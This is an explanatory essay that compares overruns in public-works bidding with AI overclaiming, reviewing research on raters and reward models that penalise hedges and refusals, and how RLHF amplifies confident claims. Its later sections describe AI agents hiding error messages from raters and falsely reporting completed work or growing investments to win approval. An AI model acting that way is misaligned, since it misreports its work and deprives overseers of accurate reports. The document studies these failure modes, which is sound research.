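If the agency's estimate was 100, the winner bid about 92 and received about 116, roughly a quarter more than its bid. The bids fit the winner's curse well, since as a group they were close to the estimate and the winning bid was below it. But an honest contractor held to its price would have received 92, whatever the work cost. The increase therefore came after the award, whether from extra work, corrections to the quantities in the contract or successful bargaining.

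Those averages don't show that contractors planned the increase. Some may have discovered during construction that they had bid too low, then looked for ways to recover the money. The final payments also exceeded the agency's own estimate, so low winning bids can't fully explain the overruns. Either the agency and the typical bidder both underestimated the work, or the projects grew, or the contractors negotiated payments higher than the original job was worth.

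An overrun doesn't by itself mean the buyer paid too much. In the bridge example, the city pays an average of 120 whether it signs for 120 and has no overrun or signs for 97.5 and has an average overrun of 23%. Makovšek and Bridge argue that public buyers pay too much attention to overruns because it is easier to measure an overrun than to tell whether a project was expensive. Their review of roads and other infrastructure found that contracts requiring high certainty about the final price carried a disproportionate premium. A contractor that expects no extra payments will include the risk in its bid.

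### The case for deception

The best-known evidence on overruns concerns the choice of projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) covers 258 transport projects worth $90 billion in 20 countries. It compares the actual construction cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, adjusting both for inflation. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, and the average overrun was 28%.

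| Type of project | Average overrun | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | 45% | 38 |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34% | 62 |
| Roads | 20% | 30 |
| All projects | 28% | 39 |

The standard deviations are large, so the averages are a poor guide to any single project. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also reviewed data on several hundred other projects, including power plants, weapons and information technology systems, and concluded that these were at least as prone to cost underestimates. In two extreme cases, the Sydney Opera House cost about 15 times the projected amount and the Concorde airliner cost 12 times.

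Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that honest error could not explain why costs were underestimated so consistently. Honest errors should produce overestimates about as often as underestimates, and of about the same size, but overestimates were rarer and smaller. Estimates should also have improved with experience, but the data showed no improvement over 70 years. They rejected optimism bias as the main cause for the same reason, since they found it implausible that a whole profession would fail to learn from its errors for so long. They concluded that lying was the best explanation, because forecasters had strong incentives to produce low figures and faced weak penalties for being wrong.

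The most direct support came from interviews Martin Wachs held in the 1980s with planners, engineers and consultants who had worked on American public transport projects. Many told him they had revised their forecasts until the figures satisfied their superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered the cost estimates and raised the passenger estimates for a local politician competing for a federal grant. When the finished project cost more and attracted fewer passengers than forecast, the politician blamed the planner's staff.

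These accounts leave little doubt that some forecasters knowingly understated costs, but they don't establish how often it happened. Wachs described most of his evidence as circumstantial, and he had few cases. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also said they had not provided final proof that lying was the main cause. They called for interviews with many forecasters, which would be a much better test than the distribution of errors.

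### Overruns from selection alone

*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) exposed a serious flaw in the argument from lopsided errors. Governments build only some of the projects that planners propose, and low estimates help a project get chosen, so the projects they build are subject to the optimizer's curse.

Their proof also covers cases in which the highest forecast doesn't always win. A higher forecast only has to make a project more likely to go ahead, so politics, chance and other considerations can also affect the decision.

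To see how large the effect might be, Eliasson and Fosgerau took 461 road and rail investments that were candidates for Sweden's 2010–2021 transport plan. They treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones and created forecasts by adding random errors, set so that the average overrun would be zero if Sweden built every project. They then picked the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs.

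When the errors had a standard deviation of 0.3, or roughly 30% of the true value, the chosen projects had an average cost overrun of about 15%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it was about 30%, close to the 28% in the data from 2002. Stricter selection increased the overruns. When Eliasson and Fosgerau enlarged the pool tenfold and chose 10% of the projects, a standard deviation of 0.4 led to an overrun of almost 40%.

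The simulation shows only that selection could have produced overruns of the observed size. Eliasson and Fosgerau chose the error sizes themselves because nobody has data on the true costs of rejected projects. They also compared their results with average overruns, so matching the 28% doesn't mean that selection would also push 86% of projects over budget. They concluded that they had refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his claim that promoters lie.

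Selection also weakens the argument from lack of learning. If forecasters' estimates are right on average across all proposals, they have no general bias to correct, even if the projects that get built keep running over budget. Overruns should still shrink if forecasts become more precise. The steady overruns over 70 years are therefore a problem for the selection account only if forecasting improved in that time or competition between projects weakened.

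Even with large errors, the projects chosen in the simulation had a much better ratio of benefits to costs than a random set would have had. But a government that responds to overruns by demanding a higher forecast ratio will be more disappointed, because projects will then need even more flattering forecasts to qualify.

### The dispute over the baseline

The size of an overrun depends heavily on which estimate it is measured from. In 2018, Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two researchers in construction management, attacked the work of Flyvbjerg's group, calling its findings "myths" and "fake news". One of their main objections was that measuring from the budget at the decision to build inflates the overrun because that budget comes too early. They preferred the budget at the signing of the contract, arguing that projects change during planning and the early estimate may not describe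 the final project.

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that the right baseline depends on the question. Overrun should be measured from the contract price to judge a contractor, but from the figure politicians saw to judge whether they had good information when they approved the project. This seems right, but it means the 28% does not measure how much contractors exceed their bids, because much of it may arise before any firm has bid.

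The two sides also disagreed about the data. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited five studies of highway work in individual US states, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues rejected as not comparable. Projects in those studies averaged about one to five million dollars, against $349 million in the 2002 sample, and the studies measured overruns from the contract price. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also objected that the 2002 sample was not representative. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agreed, and had said so in the original article, but argued that well-run projects are more likely to have usable records, so true overruns are probably larger than the sample shows.

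An Australian report by the Grattan Institute, a think tank, shows how much such choices matter. Its researchers collected data on 51 projects by hand and found overruns in 65% of them, averaging 52%. In a commercial database of 542 projects, they found overruns in only 34%, averaging 24%. They had removed 56 extreme cases from the database and assumed that projects without early cost figures had no early overrun. Flyvbjerg and colleagues criticized both decisions, with good reason, since each lowers the measured overrun. They also pointed out that in Love's own earlier study, 55 of 58 Australian projects had overruns even when measured from the contract.

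By 2018, Flyvbjerg's group no longer considered optimism an unlikely explanation for overruns. They described delusion and deception as complementary, and called human bias, both psychological and political, the root cause. But they also repeated the argument that honest errors would be close to random, which doesn't hold when a government used the estimates to choose the projects. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, answered that the evidence for the psychological explanation was an artifact of the methods used.

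Swedish cost estimates can look terrible or quite accurate, depending on which estimate is used as the baseline. Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, found that estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average between a project's first appearance in the national plan and the point when it was ready to start. But for the 276 projects that Sweden finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost was only 4% above the estimate at the final go-ahead, and the median difference was 1%.

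During planning, costs rose by 20% or less for half of the projects, while a minority with enormous increases pulled up the average. The most common change was close to zero. Eliasson infers that early estimates reflect the most likely cost of a project. Such an estimate will be too low on average if costs can rise much further than they can fall, even if the estimator is honest and the government builds every project.

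Eliasson's main explanation is that Sweden commits to projects too early. In principle, the government can cancel a project at several points as better information arrives, but it rarely does. Local authorities and landowners can therefore demand expensive additions in return for their cooperation, and managers have little reason to look for savings. These cost increases reflect real changes to the project, so they would have occurred even if the first estimate had accurately forecast the cost of the original design.

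### What final costs cannot show

The explanations make different predictions, but mostly about things that are hard to observe. The table shows what one would expect if each were the only cause.

| Cause | Estimates for rejected projects | Estimator's private expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism bias | Too low on average | Same as the published figure |
| Deliberate understatement | Too low on average | Higher than the published figure |
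| Selection | Too high on average | Same as the published figure |

Nobody learns what a rejected project would have cost, and estimators who expected a higher figure have good reasons not to say so. Data on completed projects contain only the published estimate and the final cost, and all three causes make the estimate the lower of the two.

Comparing types of projects does little to show whether overruns come from deception or selection. Flyvbjerg and colleagues speculated in 2002 that roads have smaller overruns than rail because American states receive most highway money by formula, whereas rail projects often have to win votes or grants. Competition gives promoters a reason to understate costs, but it also favors projects whose estimates are low by chance, so the pattern fits both explanations equally well. Rail costs may also be harder to estimate.

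The small overruns after Sweden's final go-ahead are more informative, because they make it unlikely that Swedish engineers use methods that systematically understate the cost of a finished design. They also fit selection as the explanation, since almost every project that reaches this stage goes ahead. The early figures could still be deliberately understated. Eliasson sees little reason for the Transport Administration to do this, since its budget doesn't depend on the estimates for individual projects, but local promoters do have a motive.

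Eliasson and Fosgerau derived one prediction that researchers can check using completed projects alone. If a forecast is simply the true payoff plus an error, the average overestimate should be smaller for projects that turn out to be very good, because those would have been chosen without a lucky forecast. Finding this pattern would support selection, but it wouldn't rule out some deception as well. Researchers can also use records of unsuccessful bids, which preserve the losing firms' estimates even though those firms never do the work. The 148 construction tenders had such records, which show that the winners bid low relative to the group but not which winners knew they were doing so.

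## Whether people and reward models prefer confident claims to admitted limits

Researchers have to measure whether raters prefer the agent that promises more, because raters, unlike a city that always accepts the lowest bid, have no rule that builds in such a preference. The clearest measurements come from question answering, where a model that doesn't know the answer can either make one up or decline.

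### False answers and refusals

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared people's reactions to an AI system's answers and refusals. Each of the 599 U.S. adults in the study read 18 questions on topics such as health, law and finance, along with the system's responses. Some responses were correct. Others were hallucinations, which here meant false answers that the researchers had AI models write on purpose. The rest were refusals, in which the system said it was unable to answer.

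Each participant saw one of five versions of the system. One version never refused to answer. Two versions refused 2 of the 18 questions, and two refused 4. In each pair, one version gave no reason for refusing and the other gave a short one, such as having found conflicting information. Half of the remaining responses were correct and half were false. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

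| Version of the system | Correct answers | False answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never refused | 3.78 | 2.97 | – |
| Refused 2 of 18, no reason | 3.75 | 2.98 | 1.23 |
| Refused 2 of 18, with a reason | 3.77 | 2.99 | 1.91 |
| Refused 4 of 18, no reason | 3.75 | 3.03 | 1.24 |
| Refused 4 of 18, with a reason | 3.78 | 3.09 | 1.41 |

In every version that refused, participants rated correct answers highest and refusals lowest. A false answer and a refusal both leave the person without the right answer, so the difference in satisfaction between them, 1.1 to 1.8 points on the five-point scale, is a rough estimate of the approval gap. If a developer used these ratings as the reward in training, guessing would always be rewarded more than refusing, because even an answer that was certain to be wrong would score about 3.0, while the highest-rated refusals scored 1.9.

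The participants had some sense of which answers were false, rating the accuracy of correct answers at about 3.9 out of 5 and false answers at about 3.1. Nahar and colleagues conclude that satisfaction depends on more than perceived accuracy, and that people may value getting a definite answer. This seems right, but 3.1 is near the middle of the scale, so the typical participant was probably unsure about the false answers. The experiment doesn't show that people would choose an answer they knew to be false. The participants also weren't told to reward honesty, but a developer can tell paid raters to do so.

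When the system refused only twice, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, the increase was small and not statistically significant. Even with two refusals and a reason for each, average satisfaction across all 18 responses was 3.21, compared with 3.38 for the system that never refused, a difference that was only just significant. This comparison makes refusals look a little worse than it should, because they replaced correct answers as often as false ones. But if both refusals had replaced false answers, the average would still have been only about 3.26.

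At the end, participants rated the whole system on qualities such as competence, trustworthiness and usefulness, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the five versions. The approval gap might therefore be much smaller if developers collected ratings of whole sessions, although preference training usually compares single responses. The gap may also depend on who rates. Participants with a strong need for definite answers rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the others, and they were worse at telling correct answers from false ones.

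### Refusals on ethical grounds

Developers also train models to decline requests that could cause harm, even when the models are able to fulfill them. Nahar and colleagues cite work by Pasch, who found that users penalized these ethical refusals substantially compared with ordinary responses. But a person who gets such a refusal may feel accused of bad intentions or suspect that the model is withholding something useful. Neither reaction is likely when an agent lacks a tool, so the penalty for ethical refusals is a poor guide to the penalty for admitting inability.

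The wording of a refusal strongly affects how people rate it. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate responses to requests that could be harmful or harmless depending on the user's purpose. Participants liked full compliance best, followed by "partial compliance", which lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

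Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a deliberately vague or incomplete answer that never mentions refusing, unlike the honest offer to convert most of the billing software. In the migration example, a partially compliant agent would convert what it could and not mention the database code. Participants liked partial compliance more than any other way of not doing what the user asked. The style closest to an admission openly declined the request and offered related information instead. Participants liked it less than partial compliance but more than a flat refusal.

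Zheng and colleagues also scored these styles with five reward models and with GPT-4o as a judge. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the refusals. When the user's stated purpose was malicious, several of the models ranked a flat refusal first, which is unsurprising because developers want models to refuse dangerous requests. A reward model could therefore reward such refusals and still penalize an agent for admitting that it lacks a tool.

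### A penalty for hedging

A model can also admit a limit by giving an answer and warning that it may be wrong. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues tested how a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant scored such warnings. They paired questions about the capitals of various countries with the opening words of a response. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86.

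This reward model scored emphatic openings well below plain ones and penalized hedging heavily. Zhou and colleagues found a similar but much weaker pattern in the preference datasets used to train it. Emphatic language was slightly more common in the texts annotators rejected than in those they chose (2.95% vs. 2.72%). Hedges were also more common in rejected texts (5.02% vs. 4.47%). In direct comparisons, annotators preferred hedged texts 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

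These differences are small, and they don't prove that annotators objected to the hedges themselves, since hedged texts may also have contained more mistakes or less information. The reward model's penalty looks far larger. Developers usually train reward models so that if two scores differ by d, the predicted probability that a rater will prefer the higher-scoring response is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). If that holds here, the difference of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time. The annotators' choices don't suggest such a strong preference. But the reward model was scoring fragments that never reached an answer, so the figure may not apply to complete responses.

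Zhou and colleagues also showed 25 people only the opening of an AI agent's answer and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up themselves. People relied on answers with plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on those with emphatic ones. When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. People evidently treat an unqualified statement as a confident one, so an agent that doesn't mention that it lacks a tool can gain much the same trust as one that boasts its migration is flawless.

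*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) gives more direct evidence that human raters prefer assertive outputs, because it compared outputs that varied in assertiveness. This fits the results of Zhou and colleagues, since annotators would prefer assertive text whether they liked emphasis or disliked hedging. Assertiveness also distorted the annotators' judgments of errors. That matters more for overclaiming, because it means confident wording can affect how raters assess the work itself, even when they are trying to find mistakes.

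### Newer reward models

Developers have since built much better reward models, but the penalty remains. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested the OpenAssistant model alongside four newer ones that were at or near the top of a leading benchmark. They took correct and wrong answers to questions on mathematics, general knowledge and other subjects, and added a version of each that began with "I'm not entirely sure". A reward model that can tell which answer is correct should then rank the four versions as follows:

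correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct.

All five reward models preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same wrong answer with one, when they should have preferred the hedged one. This is strong evidence of an approval gap, because the two responses differ only in their claim of certainty. When the hedge was on the correct answer, the models' accuracy at choosing correct answers over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. A reward model can reasonably score a hedged correct answer somewhat lower than a direct one, but should still rank it above a wrong answer.

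In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores from 0 to 10 to pairs of better and worse responses from a reward model benchmark. When reward models compared two copies of the same response, they consistently preferred the copy with a score of 7 or more to the copy with a score of 3 or less, whether the response was the better or the worse of its pair. They also chose the worse response over the better one much more often when the worse one had a high score and the better one had a low score.

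This does not necessarily contradict the finding that emphatic language scored below plain language, because Leng and colleagues compared high confidence with low confidence, not with a response that did not state a confidence level. A low number may act like a hedge, in which case the preference would again come from a penalty for doubt.

Training with a biased reward model doesn't always make a model overconfident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with one of the newer reward models from this test. The small model's stated confidence rose only in runs that also penalized long responses.

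### Correcting the reward

Fein and colleagues tried to remove the penalty without retraining the reward models. They compared each model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) for hedged and direct versions of the same answers, and used the average difference as a direction associated with hedging. They then subtracted the part of each activation that lay along this direction. This significantly reduced the bias in all five reward models, while their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. Each corrected model still preferred direct wording when it had ranked the answers correctly, but now preferred hedged wording when it had ranked them incorrectly.

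A similar correction for confidence labels of low, medium and high was less reliable. For one reward model, it raised the correlation between the preferred label and the correctness of the answer from 0.18 to 0.39. But removing 50% more of the signal reduced the correlation to about zero, so the correction would need tuning for each reward model.

Leng and colleagues proposed two other corrections, named after PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used. One of them, PPO-M, gives the reward model extra training on pairs of responses with random confidence scores attached. The training minimizes

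loss = −log σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − log σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high)),

where R is the reward model's score, "high" and "low" are the attached confidence levels, and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is small when the reward model prefers high confidence on the better response and low confidence on the worse one.

The alternative, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores. It removes the stated confidence from the response before scoring it, then compares the score r with a running average a of recent scores:

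adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − a) × (s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that scores 2 will earn 2.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and 1.2 if it stated 10%. An answer that scores 0 will earn −0.8 with 90% confidence and 0.8 with 10%. High confidence therefore pays only when the answer scores above average.

The table shows the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, for an 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3. The model answered without reasoning step by step. For the second row, Leng and colleagues asked for confidence scores during training but used the original reward model.

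| Training method | Science questions (SciQ) | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Grade-school math (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| PPO with confidence scores, uncorrected | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| PPO-M | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| PPO-C | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Both corrections reduced the error on all four tests with little change in accuracy. The improvement on the math problems was small in practice. The model solved only 10–12% of them with any of these methods, and its stated confidence remained close to 100%.

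PPO-M and PPO-C made the model better calibrated but did not reliably improve its ability to identify which of its answers were wrong. On CommonsenseQA, the AUROC for this ability was 0.58 after standard training, 0.56 with PPO-M and 0.58 with PPO-C. On the science questions, it fell from 0.65 to 0.61 with PPO-M and 0.59 with PPO-C.

Neither method checks whether an answer is correct. PPO-M treats the response that raters preferred as the better one, and PPO-C treats an answer as good if the reward model scores it above average. If a wrong answer is persuasive enough to win approval, both methods will encourage the model to state it with high confidence.

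### Human advisers

People who sell advice face a similar incentive. In 2011, Radzevick and Moore reported experiments in which advisers expressed more confidence when they competed for clients. Advisers in a crowded market may have to sound sure, because clients who cannot check the advice in advance have little else to judge it by.

However, Nahar and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Gaertig and Simmons, which found that people did not necessarily respond badly when advisers expressed uncertainty. They also cite evidence that advisers can seem more expert if their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. An AI system that admits when it doesn't know something might therefore gain credibility for its other answers.

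Nahar and colleagues tested for this effect and found that participants rated the answers of systems that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of the system that never did. But half of the answers given were false for every system, so refusing was not a sign that a system was careful about what it answered. A system that refused mainly when it would have been wrong might have earned more trust.

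According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how language models express doubt, confident speakers seem persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues ran a game with 50 trivia questions in which participants decided each round whether to rely on an AI agent's answer, then learned the outcome.

In one version of the game, the agent gave five confident but wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. After that, it sounded confident only when it was right. Participants made the right decision 76% of the time in the first 20 rounds and 86% afterward. In another version, the agent hedged five correct answers in the early rounds. Participants did worse at first, at 66%, but reached 98% once the agent's wording became reliable. With only 25 people in each version, the exact figures are uncertain, but overconfidence seems to have hurt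 participants' decisions for longer than excessive caution did.

A rater who compares two responses may never find out which one was right. In that case, the agent gains from sounding confident without risking its reputation. Feedback like that in the game would probably narrow the approval gap, though Zhou and colleagues measured people's decisions rather than their approval.

### From answers to agents' work

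Raters in these experiments did not compare claims about whether an agent could finish a long task, or two reports of the same unfinished work. The gap in approval between confident claims and admitted limits could be smaller or larger for agents than for factual answers.

The gap may be smaller for agents, because an agent that admits it can't convert the database code can still convert the rest of the billing software. The refusals that Nahar and colleagues tested gave people at most a reason for the refusal. A customer may also value the warning, because finding the fault after the software goes into use would be much worse than getting a trivia question wrong.

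But agents' work is often harder to judge. Few people can tell from a short message whether a large program works, even though many can sense that an answer about health or law is doubtful. An agent's claim that it can finish a task is harder still to judge, because the rater has to assess it before any work exists.

Researchers could test this directly by taking one partly finished migration and writing two reports about it, one claiming that the work is complete and one mentioning the unconverted database code. They would ask raters which report they prefer, and half the raters would also see the result of an outcome check before choosing. The choices of the other half would show the approval gap for completion claims, and comparing the two groups would show how much an outcome check reduces it.

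A similar test for feasibility claims could compare an unqualified promise, an admission of the limit, and a stated 70% chance of success. Research on reward models suggests that they might penalize the 70% estimate as a hedge. Gaertig and Simmons's findings give some reason to hope that people would not penalize it.

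## How training on approval could favour overclaiming, and how far this resembles bidding

Raters' preferences affect an agent only through training, which can turn a slight preference into a near-certain habit. Training can also lead an agent to overclaim when raters don't prefer confident claims, or when they would punish a false claim but can't recognize one. These mechanisms can operate together, but each depends on different assumptions, so evidence for one doesn't support the others.

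### Choosing the stronger claim

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing the billing migration, but the chance it states varies each time it receives the request, averaging 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A rater who wants the migration done compares two otherwise identical responses, one stating a 45% chance and the other 58%, and picks the 58%. The rater could make this choice without any liking for confident language, because they are using the figure as information, as a city does with a low bid.

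By the same arithmetic as in the tenders, the higher of two such claims averages 50 + 0.56 × 10, or 55.6%. The agent's claims are right on average, but the chosen ones average 5.6 points too high. If the rater ignored the claims and chose by coding style, the chosen claims would average 50%.

Training then makes the agent's responses more like the chosen ones. In the simplest version, the agent's claims after each round have the same distribution as that round's winning claims. Picking the higher of two claims, and then the higher of two winners, is the same as picking the highest of four. After five rounds, the agent's claims have the same distribution as the highest of 32 original claims.

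| Rounds of training | Equivalent to the highest of | Average claim | Real chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 55.6% | 50% |
| 2 | 4 | 60.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 64.2% | 50% |
| 5 | 32 | 70.7% | 50% |

The increases get smaller because each round draws on the same original variation. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on choosing among sampled responses, gives the standard limit that the highest of N normally distributed values is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean. But if the claims kept varying by 10 points around each new average, every round would add another 5.6 points, bringing the average claim to 78% after five rounds.

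Two claims may differ partly because one response proposes a better plan. Suppose the true chances of success vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the errors in the claims still have a standard deviation of 10. On average, the higher claim is then 6.3 points above the mean, of which 1.3 reflect a better plan and 5.0 are error. The rater is right to pick the higher claim, but training on that choice improves the agent's plans only a little while inflating its claims much more.

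These choices don't record why raters preferred the stronger claims, so a reward model trained on them will score such claims highly whether the raters wanted the response more likely to succeed or just enjoyed the confidence. Telling raters each response's true chance of success could separate the two motives, because a rater who cared only about success would then stop favoring the stronger claim.

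### From a slight preference to a near-certain habit

Reward models usually follow the *Bradley–Terry model*, described earlier, in which each response has a score r and raters prefer the higher-scoring of two responses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores. So if raters prefer a claim to an admission 60% of the time, the claim's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405.

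Developers usually don't let the model pursue the score without restraint. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage of training, so that training maximizes

average score − β × KL(π, π₀).

In this formula, π₀ is the original model's probability of writing each response, and π is the trained model's. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the trained model's responses, and it is zero if the two models are identical. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

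At the best possible π, moving a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so r − β ln(π/π₀) must be the same for every response. It follows that π is proportional to π₀ × e^(r/β), and therefore

odds of claiming after training = odds before × e^(0.405/β) = odds before × 1.5^(1/β).

With β = 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. An agent that used to claim and admit equally often would now claim about 58 times for every admission. Even a 51% preference would have a noticeable effect.

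| Share of comparisons in which raters prefer the claim | Odds of claiming after training | Share of responses that claim |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 51% | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 52% | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| 55% | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 60% | 58 to 1 | 98% |

By the same formula, if raters preferred admissions 60% of the time, the agent would end up admitting its limits 98% of the time. The result also depends heavily on β. With β = 1 and a 60% preference for claims, the agent would claim in 60% of its responses. The starting point matters too. With β = 0.1, an agent that originally claimed only 1% of the time would reach 37%, and one that never claimed would not start.

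Real training may stop short of this optimum. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed what a reward model favored, the resulting change in a small language model leveled off at about half of what the formula implies (*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*). Halving the exponent here would give odds of about 8 to 1, so the agent would still claim 88% of the time. The right correction is uncertain because their main runs used a β of 0.005, much smaller than the 0.1 used here. In one of their experiments, the shortfall is consistent with a small additional penalty, which would matter less at the larger β. They also found that β did not affect how fast the model changed at first.

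The calculation treats all claims as equally appealing, but real claims vary. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally that, at the optimum, a behavior becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with e^(r/β) among the original model's responses to a request. When β is large, this depends mainly on whether responses with the behavior score higher on average. When β is small, a few very high scores can outweigh the average.

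For example, suppose nine out of ten false claims are clumsy and score 0.2 below an admission, while one in ten is convincing and scores 0.5 above it. False claims then score 0.13 lower on average. If false claims and admissions start out equally common, training with β = 1 would reduce false claims slightly, to 47% of responses. With β = 0.1, false claims would outnumber admissions by 15 to 1, and nearly all of them would be convincing. A developer who checked only the average score would conclude that the reward model discouraged overclaiming.

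Shapira and colleagues tested their account on sycophancy. For each question in which a user stated a false belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they picked the highest-scoring of several new responses, agreement became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Because correction scored higher on most questions, an average over all of them would have hidden the harm.

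The theory has also predicted changes in style well. Wang and colleagues altered how much a reward model valued headers, lists and other features of a response. Before training began, they forecast each change from the covariance between the feature and the change in reward, measured among responses to the same prompt. They predicted the direction correctly for all 20 changes with a consistent forecast, and the forecasts explained 82% of the standardized change after 200 steps. None of these features was a claim about the agent's own work, but the formula is not specific to formatting.

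### When the rater cannot see the failure

A rater who dislikes false claims can still reward them by mistake. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a rater who sees only part of what an agent did, such as a log of its commands. The rater forms a belief about the rest and judges the attempt by its expected value under that belief, here called its apparent value. The difference between the apparent and true values is the *overestimation error* when the apparent value is higher and the *underestimation error* when it is lower. Ordinary RLHF trains for apparent value because the rater's choices reflect only that value.

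Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong, each relative to some reference behavior:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the agent has a higher average apparent value and a higher average overestimation error.
- *Overjustification* means that the agent has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower average true value.

An overjustifying agent gives up real value to make its work look as good as it is. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

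Their main theorem assumes that whatever happens always produces the same view for the rater. Suppose that the behavior with the highest apparent value isn't the best in truth, and that the truly best behavior doesn't look best. Then the best-looking behavior must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the truly best one. The reason is that, on average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error.

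The best-looking behavior has a higher apparent value and a lower true value, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and can suppress error messages. The numbers here are invented for illustration. The installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −2, and a failure with a hidden error −4, because the user will waste time finding it. Not attempting is worth 0. A success always appears in the log, but a hidden failure leaves the same empty log as no attempt. When the log is empty, the rater believes there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure, so an empty log has an apparent value of 0.2 × (−4) = −0.8.

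| What the agent does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Installs with errors visible | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Installs with errors hidden | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Does not attempt it | 0.0 | −0.8 |

Training on this rater's choices would favor hiding errors, although the rater considers a hidden failure the worst outcome. If the rater suspected a hidden failure more than half the time, installing with visible errors would look best. Lang and colleagues ran a similar example with a simulated rater, and the agent stopped hiding errors at the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

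A rater who is too suspicious can cause the opposite problem. In the paper's other example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the user would rather not read. A rater who takes silence to mean that the agent did nothing will teach it to produce the unwanted log.

The agent in these examples hides evidence but makes no claims. Lang and colleagues mention agents that tell the rater about the outcome, such as one that falsely assures its owner that investments are growing, but leave them out of the analysis. The argument extends to completion claims if the agent's message counts as part of what the rater sees. A false report that every file is converted then works like a suppressed error. The argument fits feasibility claims less well, because there is no failure to hide before the work starts.

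Lang and colleagues show that the problem carries over to Direct Preference Optimization, which skips the reward model, because that method still fits the agent to the same mistaken choices. A rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves, and reasoned perfectly, would judge it correctly on average without seeing anything. Such a rater would give no weight to a report of success from an agent that always reports success. But real raters don't have this knowledge, and it would go out of date as training changed the agent.

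### When claiming pays

Raters catch some false claims and miss others, so whether claiming pays depends on how often they catch them. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1, and so does a failure that the rater misses. A failure that the rater detects earns −1, and an admission earns 0.3. If p is the chance of success and d is the share of failures that raters detect, a claim earns on average

p + (1 − p)(1 − d) − (1 − p)d = 1 − 2(1 − p)d.

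This exceeds 0.3 when d is below 0.35/(1 − p). For an agent with a 20% chance of success, claiming scores higher unless raters detect at least about 44% of failures.

| Chance of success | Detection rate needed to make admitting pay |
|---|---|
| 0% | 35% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 65% or more | Claiming is at least as good even if raters detect every failure |

Raters can miss more failures on hopeless tasks than on doubtful ones before training favours claiming, because an agent that cannot succeed risks being caught every time it says it can. At the other end of the table, where success is likely, a claim isn't necessarily an overclaim, since an agent with an 80% chance of success should usually attempt the task. It would still overclaim if it promised success without qualification.

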